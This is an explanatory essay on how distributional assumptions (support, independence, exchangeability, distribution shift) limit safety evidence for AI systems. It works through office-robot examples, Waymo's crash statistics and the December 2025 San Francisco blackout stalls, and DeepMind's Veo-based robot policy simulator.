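# Distributional assumptions in AI world models, and how to test claims of distribution-independence

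## What a distributional assumption is and what "distribution-free" can mean

A distributional assumption is a premise about which events a system can encounter, how likely each one is, how they depend on one another, or whether any of this changes. People who test an AI system for safety make such assumptions because they observe a sample of situations and draw a conclusion about the rest. People who prove a system safe also make them, because the proof starts from a world model, a hand-written or learned description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed methods that need fewer of these assumptions, and often call these methods "distribution-free". The term has at least three meanings, and some assumption remains under each.

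Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. On a dry floor, it always stops when someone steps in front of it. On a wet floor, it sometimes slides, and it hits something on 2 of every 100 wet trips. The engineers' estimate of how often it will hit something in use depends on how often they assume the floor will be wet.

### What engineers can assume about a wet floor

The support of a distribution is the set of events to which it gives nonzero probability. Engineers set the support when they choose test cases, often without noticing. If they test a robot only on dry tile, damp tile and wet carpet, they have assumed that it will never encounter spilled cooking oil, and more runs on wet carpet won't test that assumption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered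 a pet tries to wash one with soap.

A distribution's shape is how likely each possible event is. A simulator needs a distribution to run, because some number has to set how often a corridor is wet, whether a programmer enters it or a model learns it from recorded footage. Suppose the simulated corridors are wet on 1 trip in 100, and the robot collides on 2% of wet trips and never on dry ones. It then collides on 0.01 × 0.02 of its trips, or 1 in 5,000. If corridors in the real building are wet on 1 trip in 10, the true rate is 1 in 500, even though the simulator reproduces the physics of sliding perfectly.

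Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Testers usually assume independence by using a statistical formula that relies on it to multiply probabilities. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 trips without a collision. If the true collision rate were 1 in 1,000 and the trips were independent, the chance of no collisions would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So the tester can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But suppose the robot makes 30 trips a day, and each day the cleaners mop either the whole building or none of it. In the extreme case, where a day's 30 trips succeed or fail together, the log holds only 100 independent observations, and the same reasoning supports a bound of only about 3 in 100.

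The probabilities may also change over time. Engineers who test the robot in July and put it to work in January, when people come in with snow on their boots, face a distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution a system was tested on and the one it meets in use. A proof's premises can also stop being true. For example, a proof may assume that the wheels can always slow the robot by two metres per second every second, which is true of new tyres but false after a year of wear. Vovk (2025) recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* that Leibniz raised this concern with Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, arguing that causes change, so probabilities do too.

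### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Most statistical guarantees assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. Exchangeability, a slightly weaker assumption, requires only that the joint probability of the data is the same in any order.

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not independent. Barber's *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* gives drawing without replacement as an example. Suppose a cleaner in the office building mops exactly three of ten corridors, and the robot visits all ten in random order. There are 120 ways to arrange three wet corridors among ten visits, and each has the same probability, so the sequence is exchangeable. The outcomes are not independent,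 however. The second corridor visited is wet with probability 3/10, but if the first was wet, only two of the remaining nine are, and the probability falls to 2/9.

Trips across a floor that dries slowly are not exchangeable, because wet trips come in runs even if their long-run share never changes. Three wet trips followed by seven dry ones are more likely than three wet trips scattered among the seven dry ones. Barber lists dependent time series as a non-example of exchangeability, even when they are stationary (their statistical behaviour does not drift). This matters more for robots than for most subjects of statistics, because consecutive moments in a building resemble each other.

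Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d., but how much weaker depends on whether the sequence is finite. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones, as if someone drew a wetness rate at random once and each corridor was then wet independently at that rate. Vovk argues that the two assumptions therefore amount to the same thing for infinite sequences, since any data that would lead a statistician to reject one would also lead them to reject the other. For finite sequences the two can differ, as the mopped corridors show. In a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, one wet corridor is evidence of a high rate, so it can never make the next corridor less likely to be wet. But in the mopped building, one wet corridor lowers the probability that the next is wet from 30% to 22%.

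### How one wrong premise widens the gap

The model-reality gap is the difference between what a world model predicts and what happens. It can be large even when almost everything in the model is right.

Suppose the robot crosses two corridors on each trip. One wet corridor soaks its brake pads without disabling the brakes, but two in a row make them fail. Each corridor is wet on 1 trip in 100, and the world model estimates this correctly. But the model also treats the corridors as independent, so it calculates the chance of brake failure as 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. At 1,000 trips a day, that is one failure every ten days. In fact, a single roof leak wets both corridors, and when the first is wet, the second is wet half the time. The true chance is therefore 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, which means five failures a day. The model's estimate is wrong by a factor of 50, and checking each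 corridor separately would not reveal the error.

Mistakes about shape are sometimes easier to repair. A tester who knows the new frequencies can use importance weighting, a standard remedy described by Amodei and colleagues, which counts each test case according to how much more or less common it is in use than in testing. If 1% of test trips were on wet floors and the new building has 10%, each wet test trip counts ten times and each dry one about 0.91 times. The estimate moves from 1 collision in 5,000 trips to the correct 1 in 500. This method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may change in frequency but what follows from each input stays the same. A wet floor in the new building has to be as slippery as a wet floor in the old one. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and they note that the weighted estimate becomes highly variable when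 the two distributions are far apart. Reweighting the log cannot correct for missing support, because the weight for an event that never occurred in testing, such as an oil spill, would require dividing by zero.

### Three meanings of "distribution-free"

According to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (N)*, a 1942 paper by the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz was the first to use the phrase "non-parametric case", meaning that the functional form of the distribution is unknown. By 1960, when Bradley surveyed such methods for the US Air Force in *Distribution-Free Statistical Tests*, popular usage had equated "non-parametric" with "distribution-free". Bradley defined a distribution-free test as one that makes no assumption about the precise form of the sampled population, but called the term "somewhat deceptive". Such tests frequently require a continuous distribution,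 and sometimes require that two populations have identical shapes. They avoid further assumptions by replacing magnitudes with ranks or counts, whose distribution a statistician can usually work out in advance. In learning theory, the idea goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which models a learner that receives examples from a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature" and must, with high probability, find a rule that errs on only a small fraction of examples from that same distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extended the model and wrote of "distribution-free learnability".

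#### Any shape, provided it stays the same

Valiant's model is a clear instance of the first meaning. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution looks like, so long as testing and use share it. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out a basic bound. A learner has a finite list of |H| candidate rules and picks one that agrees with every example so far. If the number of independent examples is

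m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule errs on at most a fraction ε of future cases. The proof is short. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Adding this up over all |H| candidates gives at most δ. For a single candidate, an ε of 1 in 1,000 and a δ of 5%, the formula returns the 3,000 clean trips of the earlier calculation. For a choice among 1,000 braking rules it asks for about 9,900.

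The distribution doesn't appear in the formula because the same distribution supplies the examples and weights the errors. The robot gets little practice on floors it seldom crosses, but mistakes there also add little to its error rate. The formula still requires that the examples be independent and that the distribution stay the same. Amodei and colleagues call the stability requirement an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in most machine-learning systems, which are sure to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. They consider that condition hard to check and rare in practice. Servedio defends it as natural, arguing that an animal that has learned what to eat in the savannah cannot expect the lesson to hold in a rain forest.

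The guarantee also limits only the average error. A braking rule can fail on every oil spill and still satisfy the bound if spills account for fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. Valiant accepted this and held that a learned rule's behaviour on "unnatural" inputs is irrelevant. That position is reasonable for a theory of concept learning, but it suits safety engineering much less well because the worst cases there are often unnatural inputs.

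Conformal prediction, a method for putting a set of plausible outcomes around a forecast, is also distribution-free in this sense. Barber motivates such methods by arguing that an analyst who relies on a model should test its assumptions, but the test may be able to detect violations only under further assumptions, which need testing in turn. Barber therefore seeks a guarantee that holds for all data distributions. The theorem that follows still assumes that the data are exchangeable, so "all distributions" there means all distributions of a single case, while the relation between cases is constrained.

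#### Any sequence of events, for a weaker promise

Other methods do not assume a probability distribution at all. Their guarantee holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary, but it covers only the long-run frequency of errors.

A simple rule shows how this is possible. The robot keeps a stopping clearance that starts at zero. It adds 19 millimetres after each failure, meaning a trip on which the clearance was too short, and subtracts 1 after each successful trip. (A value below zero means no clearance.) After T trips with K failures, the clearance is 19K − (T − K), or 20K − T, millimetres. Suppose 1,000 millimetres is enough on any floor. Failures can then happen only while the clearance is below 1,000, so the clearance never rises above 1,019, and K can be at most (T + 1,019)/20. Over 100,000 trips the failure rate cannot exceed 5.05%, no matter how or when the floors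 get wet.

That argument assumes a limit on what can happen (some clearance suffices on every floor) and prompt feedback (the robot finds out after each trip whether its clearance was long enough). It assumes nothing about shape, independence or stability. The result is weak for safety purposes, because the bound allows a 10% failure rate over the first 1,000 trips, and an adversary can make the first 53 all fail. The bound also guarantees nothing about the next trip, or about wet trips in particular. It suits a system whose errors do little enough harm that it can learn from them.

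#### Every behaviour in a stated set

The third meaning comes from nondeterminism, a way of modelling the unknown without probabilities. Engineers write down a set of possible behaviours and require the system to be safe under every one.

Suppose the coefficient of friction μ between the robot's wheels and the floor can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A robot moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it needs about 0.26 metres on the most slippery floor. If it always starts braking with 0.3 metres of clear floor ahead, it will stop in time on every floor in this range. This guarantee covers each individual stop, rather than an average over stops, and it holds however common wet floors are, whether or not they come in runs, and whether or not January has more of them than July.

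The guarantee now depends entirely on the support, the set of friction values it covers. On oil, with a μ of 0.05, the same robot needs 1.02 metres to stop and hits whatever is in front of it, yet the proof remains valid because oil was never in the set. If the engineers add oil, the robot must slow to about 0.54 metres per second everywhere, even on dry carpet, because a method without probabilities cannot treat oil as rare. This gives them a reason to keep the set small. Amodei and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which a robot helicopter has a hard-coded manoeuvre for gaining height whenever it comes too close to the ground. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that designers could list them all for a system that runs a power grid.

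## Robotaxi mileage and the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

The simplest way to validate a self-driving car is to drive it on real streets and count its failures over the miles driven. The tester doesn't need a world model or a list of hazards, because events on the street occur in their real proportions. Much of the public case for robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, rests on such counts, and Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the industry, has a strong record on them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of Waymo's cars on the same evening, a kind of failure that its crash counts don't record.

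### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails on any given mile with probability p, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean miles can ask how large p would have to be before such a record became surprising, where "surprising" by convention means a chance below 5%. The largest p that passes this test solves

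(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, meaning that zero failures in n miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The same calculation gives the office robot's bound of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean trips.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems that come with proofs of safety, uses a million miles of driving as an example. By the rule of three, a million miles without a failure supports an upper bound no tighter than 3 failures per million miles. If the true rate is 1 per million, there is still a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of seeing no failures over that distance, and if it is 2 per million, the chance is about one in seven.

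The rule assumes that failures are independent, that future miles resemble past ones, and that the tester decides beforehand what counts as a failure, notices every failure, and doesn't pick a clean stretch from a longer record. The miles needn't all be equally dangerous. If night miles are riskier than day miles, the bound still holds for the average over the mix that the cars drove. But it doesn't automatically apply to a different mix, so a company that changes the software, enters a new city or starts using freeways needs a further argument for using the old bound.

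In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to deaths. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it did no worse, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to do this. Estimating a driverless fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded, correctly for a test fleet of that size, that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they put cars on sale.

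### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars are now a commercial service, and passengers pay for the mileage. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, according to Waymo, across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but the RAND figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths at all. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) concedes that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. For less severe outcomes there is plenty of data. The company compares its crashes per million miles on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places:

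| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo calculates intervals for its rates with a Poisson model, the usual model for counts of rare events. The 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even its upper end is less than a sixth of the benchmark count. The model assumes that crashes happen independently, which is fairly reasonable here because two robotaxis on different streets will seldom crash for the same reason.

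The estimate has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, reports that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark when the fleet had driven only 7.1 million miles.

The human benchmark needs as much care as the robotaxi count. A fleet that works mostly at night in a crowded city centre should crash more per mile than one that drives around suburbs at noon, whoever is driving. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, set out Waymo's method for dealing with this. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate the human crash rate in every cell. They then average those rates, giving each cell a weight in proportion to the miles that Waymo's cars drove there:

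benchmark = Σ (m × λ) / Σ m

Here m is the number of robotaxi miles in a cell, λ is the human crash rate in that cell, and the sums run over all cells. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have had if they had distributed their miles across the map as the robotaxis did. This applies the previous section's importance weighting to the humans' record instead of the machine's.

In San Francisco the adjustment raised the human benchmark from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, an increase of 38%, compared with 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. The adjustment can also count against Waymo. The company's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and for that period the adjustment lowered the benchmark. The benchmark rose as the service spread to the north-east of the city. Chen and colleagues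 had therefore measured a distribution shift in the fleet's own driving, and a clean record in the Sunset would have been poor evidence of how safely the cars would drive in the areas added later.

The weighting assumes that human and robotaxi miles within one cell are equally dangerous, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a cell may contain differences they cannot measure. A robotaxi that keeps pulling over for passengers outside bars may face different risks from a commuter's car that crosses the same square kilometre without stopping. The researchers also had to drop the roughly 0.01% of fleet miles that fell in cells with no human mileage. Weather leaves a larger gap. Waymo's cars don't operate in fog or rain above certain thresholds, and nobody has human mileage figures for severe weather, so reweighting is impossible there.

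Matching by time took longer, because public traffic figures are mostly annual averages. Chen and colleagues could adjust for time only in San Francisco, using figures from 2016, and could not combine this with the adjustment for place. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later used commercial traffic data to match place, day and hour together over 127 million miles in four counties. Human drivers crash 2 to 6 times as often between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average. Waymo notes that those hours account for only 1.5% of human miles, while its own fleet does proportionally four times as much overnight driving as the average human. Human drivers would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often if they had driven in the same places and at the same hours as the fleet. Against that higher benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval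 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%). The figures in the table above adjust for place but not for hour, so in this respect they probably understate the fleet's advantage.

Most of this work comes from Waymo's own staff, but an outside study also found fewer crashes, though the reduction was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers, which shows that a pooled average can hide differences between cities. Austin's higher rate may reflect a short record, since Waymo had driven so little there by mid-2024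 that Chen and colleagues left the city out of their analysis.

All this is strong evidence that the cars crash much less than people do on the streets where they have driven. But the table covers only crashes, so it leaves out a robotaxi that stops in a junction for half an hour without hitting anything, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation started the power cut at 1:09 on a Saturday afternoon. The power cut peaked about two hours later, when roughly 130,000 customers had no electricity, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo was then running about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

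Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and this mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the event, reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But in uncertain cases a car may also send a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm its choice. That person advises on the safest action but doesn't steer. These requests are normally occasional, but during the outage they came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike". A backlog formed, and some cars stood waiting in streets that the dark signals had already jammed.

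At a hearing before the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said that the cars handled the early part of the blackout without much trouble, but that requests built up as it ran on into the evening. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. The company told the same outlet that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its filing with the state regulator listed 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That must be a count of stops, since only about half as many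 cars were there.

People had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases, or about 4% of the stops. Most of the others got moving again, but some had already caused harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that caused the power cut.

Besides the remote assistants, Waymo's hotline for emergency services and its customer support were also bottlenecks. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes a passenger whose car stopped a minute from his destination. He tried customer support for about three minutes, gave up and walked home. So at least three separate queues, for cars, dispatchers and riders, filled up that evening for the same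 reason.

Outside experts at first suspected a different cause. Several told Axios that the blackout had probably knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their assistants. Smith, who was openly speculating, considered this and other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. One was that there were more requests than people to handle them and Waymo had no good way of ranking the requests, which could cause far worse delays than the staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, the assistants have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult for a system that handles each car as a separate case.

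Waymo's later account supports the overload explanation, though outsiders have had little chance to check it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a January conference with state regulators. Waymo later released the number of stoppages, but at the March hearing it still would not say how many cars it had for each remote operator. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the queue without that ratio.

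### What the protocol took for granted

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it is now changing them to suit a larger fleet. The way the system failed suggests that Waymo's planners assumed the cars would ask for help independently of one another, but the company has not said so. The planners may instead have known that a citywide blackout would swamp the assistants and judged the event too unlikely to staff for. Or they may have sized the system sensibly for a small fleet and not revised it in time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, which fits any of these explanations.

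An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a 0.001 probability of needing help in any given minute, so on average one car a minute needs help. The company has enough staff to help ten cars at once.

If cars need help independently of one another, the number of requests in a minute very closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of more than ten requests in a given minute is then about 1 in 100 million, or about one such minute every 190 years, so ten assistants seem more than enough.

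Now suppose that every request has the same cause. In 999 minutes out of 1,000 no car needs help, and in the remaining minute all 1,000 do. The chance of more than ten requests in a minute is now 1 in 1,000, so the company is overwhelmed about every 17 hours. Each car still needs help with probability 0.001 a minute, and the fleet still averages one request a minute, so an engineer who looked only at the rate per car could not tell the two companies apart.

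No real fleet is at either extreme, but even a small shared component can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose 99% of each car's requests are independent and 1% come from events that affect every car at once. A shared event then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any given minute, which works out to about once every 69 days. Occasions when more than ten cars need help at once are a thousand times as frequent as the independent model predicts, and shared events cause almost all of them.

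Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the two wet corridors under one leaking roof were a small example. A larger fleet makes such a failure worse. Adding cars makes the workload steadier when requests are independent, because the cars' troubles average out, but in a blackout that hits every car, the number of requests grows in proportion to the fleet. With 100 cars in the city, even a total blackout could produce only 100 requests at a time, and a modest team might clear them before anyone noticed. This would explain how a protocol could work well in early deployment and in smaller outages, then fail with 800 cars.

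It also explains why mileage gave so little warning. The rule of three applies to independent chances to fail, which for a citywide blackout are periods of time in the city, not miles. Chen and colleagues date the fleet's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco to January 2023, almost three years before the outage. If no blackout of that size happened in those three years, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/3, or one such blackout a year. More cars would have added millions of miles to the record in that time without changing this bound.

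Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, told Axios that the power cut was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Any distribution Waymo might have assumed would have included dark signals in its support, and the cars had a rule for them that worked thousands of times that day. But the assistants could not handle a large number of dark signals at once.

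Waymo's main remedy for this is a message to the whole fleet. Jain told the hearing that the company can now send one in a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If this works, a blackout will no longer cause a flood of requests. But all the cars will now depend on one central message, and if it is wrong, or fails to arrive because the mobile network is down, they may all make the same mistake. Waymo also promised better coordination with the city in emergencies, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a manager saying that the company now keeps a line of communication open for large events.

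### Other common causes in 2026

A fix for dark traffic signals does not help with other unfamiliar situations. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, where its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Several of the year's incidents involved more than one car.

After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park at the northern edge of San Francisco (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of charge and blocked the traffic further (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The scarce resource here was battery power, and although each car carried its own supply, one traffic jam drained them all at the same time.

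In November the common cause seems to have been inside the cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated incursions into active construction zones, and that in one incident three Waymo cars drove into the same closure on Highway 101. Waymo replied that the incident caused no injuries or collisions. It then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

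Three human drivers might also follow one another past a badly placed cone, but shared software could cause three robotaxis to make the same mistake even if they arrived an hour apart. This is an inference, because the department has not explained why all three went in. If it is right, drives by cars with identical software are never fully independent trials, however far apart the cars are. Waymo's crash comparison does not address this risk, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

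On 18 November, a week after the ban took effect, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. Several robotaxis could not get through and caused traffic jams in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had some warning. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and the water disabled another on Bayshore Boulevard. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck at once, but it does not help those still on the road.

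## Testing robots in simulators: DeepMind's Veo study and SureSim

A company that tests on real streets has to wait for rare events. Waymo's cars had driven in San Francisco for years before the blackout of December 2025. In a simulator, engineers can produce an event whenever they like, but unlike on the street, they have to choose which events to produce and rely on the simulator to show what would happen next.

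Makers of robot arms still have strong reasons to simulate. A real trial requires a robot and a person to reset the scene, and some trials, such as a robot handling a knife near someone's hand, are too dangerous to run. The usual alternative is a physics simulator, which calculates motion from equations. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these simulators need a carefully tuned model of every scene and have difficulty simulating soft objects such as cloth. Several groups have therefore started to test robots inside video generators.

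### A video generator as a test environment

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put banana in bowl", into movements. An action-conditioned video model takes the current camera images and a planned series of movements and predicts the images the cameras would record if the robot carried out the plan.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built a test environment of this kind at Google DeepMind. They started from Veo 2, the company's text-to-video model, which was already trained on a large collection of captioned videos and images. They trained it further on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, so that it could generate video that follows a given sequence of robot poses. Their robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together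 as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

Each test starts by giving the policy a single picture of a scene and an instruction. The policy chooses its next movements, and the video model generates the frames that should follow. The policy responds to those frames, and the cycle repeats until the video is eight seconds long. A person then watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

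This test involves two distributions. The testers choose the opening pictures, so they decide which scenes occur and how often. What happens next depends on patterns the model learned from its training videos. An engineer can look up and dispute the friction coefficient in a physics simulator, but a video model has no such number to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them.

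If none of the recorded robots ever gripped a wet glass, the model will still generate a video when a policy grips one in the simulator, but the glass will probably behave like a dry one. According to Mei and colleagues, video models given an unfamiliar task tend to imitate the closest example in their training data.

The recordings also contain an implicit assumption about how often attempts fail. Many are demonstrations by skilled operators, who rarely drop objects. Mei and colleagues report that models trained on too few failures can be biased towards success, for example by generating a video in which an object shifts to where it is easier to grasp. A developer could add failed attempts to the training data, but would then have to decide which failures to include.

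### What the Veo study measured

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, which had learned from a year of demonstrations by human operators. The five test tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The researchers made 80 combinations of scene and instruction by moving objects, changing the clutter and backdrop, and rewording the instructions, sometimes with spelling mistakes or in another language. They ran the policies on these combinations both in the simulator and on real robots. The whole study, including the unfamiliar scenes described below, involved more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

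They compared the two sets of results in two ways. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, captures how badly the simulator confuses the order of the policies. If policies i and j have real success rates R_i and R_j, then

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator orders the two wrongly, and 0 otherwise.

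The score is the average of each policy's largest violation, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time in reality, and 50%, 55% and 10% of the time in the simulator. The simulator swaps the first two, whose real success rates differ by 0.2, and correctly ranks the third last. The largest violations are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the score is about 0.13.

In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But its success rates were lower than the real ones, and neither correlation nor rank violation penalises that error. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and a simulator predicts 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0. A developer could use that simulator to choose the best policy, but would expect it to fail 55% of the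 time when it really fails 10% of the time.

Rank violation is also a poor measure of how well a simulator ranks policies that rarely fail. Suppose one policy succeeds 99% of the time and another 99.9%. The first fails ten times as often, but a simulator that ranks them in the wrong order has a rank violation of only 0.009, which looks excellent.

Choromanski and colleagues link the low success rates to the limitations of their simulator. The model still simulates contact between objects poorly, especially small ones, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such errors may spoil simulated attempts that would have succeeded on a real robot. Here the simulator underestimated success, whereas Mei and colleagues describe models that overestimate it, so a developer cannot assume that a learned simulator's estimates will be too low rather than too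 high.

The eight-second limit also means that the test can miss later failures. For example, a robot that puts a cup down too close to the edge of a table may pass because the video ends before the cup falls. Choromanski and colleagues regard consistent videos of a minute or more as a future milestone. They also relied on people to score every video, which limits how many tests they can run.

### Novelties that the experimenters chose

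The study's more ambitious claim is that the simulator also works "out of distribution", in scenes unlike those in the training data. To create such scenes, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to alter the overhead picture of a familiar scene, and a second version of Veo to generate the other three camera views to match. They tested four kinds of novelty:

- a red, green or blue cloth as the background
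- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches long, as a distraction
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches long, as a distraction
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep or a blue teacup

They then built the same scenes with real objects and tested five of the policies in them.

For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the soft toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. These predictions closely matched the real trials, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. The videos also showed that many of the failures with new objects happened because the policy reached for something familiar instead of the unfamiliar object named in the instruction, such as the banana instead of a pink brush. A developer could use that finding to decide what training data to collect next.

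The correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is based on only a handful of conditions. With four points, two unrelated sets of normally distributed numbers would reach a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The comparison between policies adds some support, since simulated and real success rates correlated strongly across the five policies, especially for backgrounds and distractions. All the policies did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

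It is also unclear how new these scenes were to the simulator. The policies' training data didn't include the soft toys or the teacup, but Veo 2 was trained on a huge range of videos, which probably included many soft toys and teacups. A tester wants scenes that are outside the policy's training distribution and well inside the simulator's, but using them means the study provides little evidence about events that are new to both.

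The experimenters' choices also defined a distribution. Each of the four novelties was something the team could show in the first picture, describe in a sentence, and buy or make for the real trials. An edited picture cannot show that a teacup is much heavier than it looks, so the team could not have tested one this way. Nor could they have tested a worn gripper or a person who bumps the table halfway through. The team also added only one novelty at a time, so the results do not show whether the simulator can predict the effect of a strange object on a strange background. If each worsens the other's effect, the separate results could give a false impression of safety, as they did with the office robot's two wet corridors.

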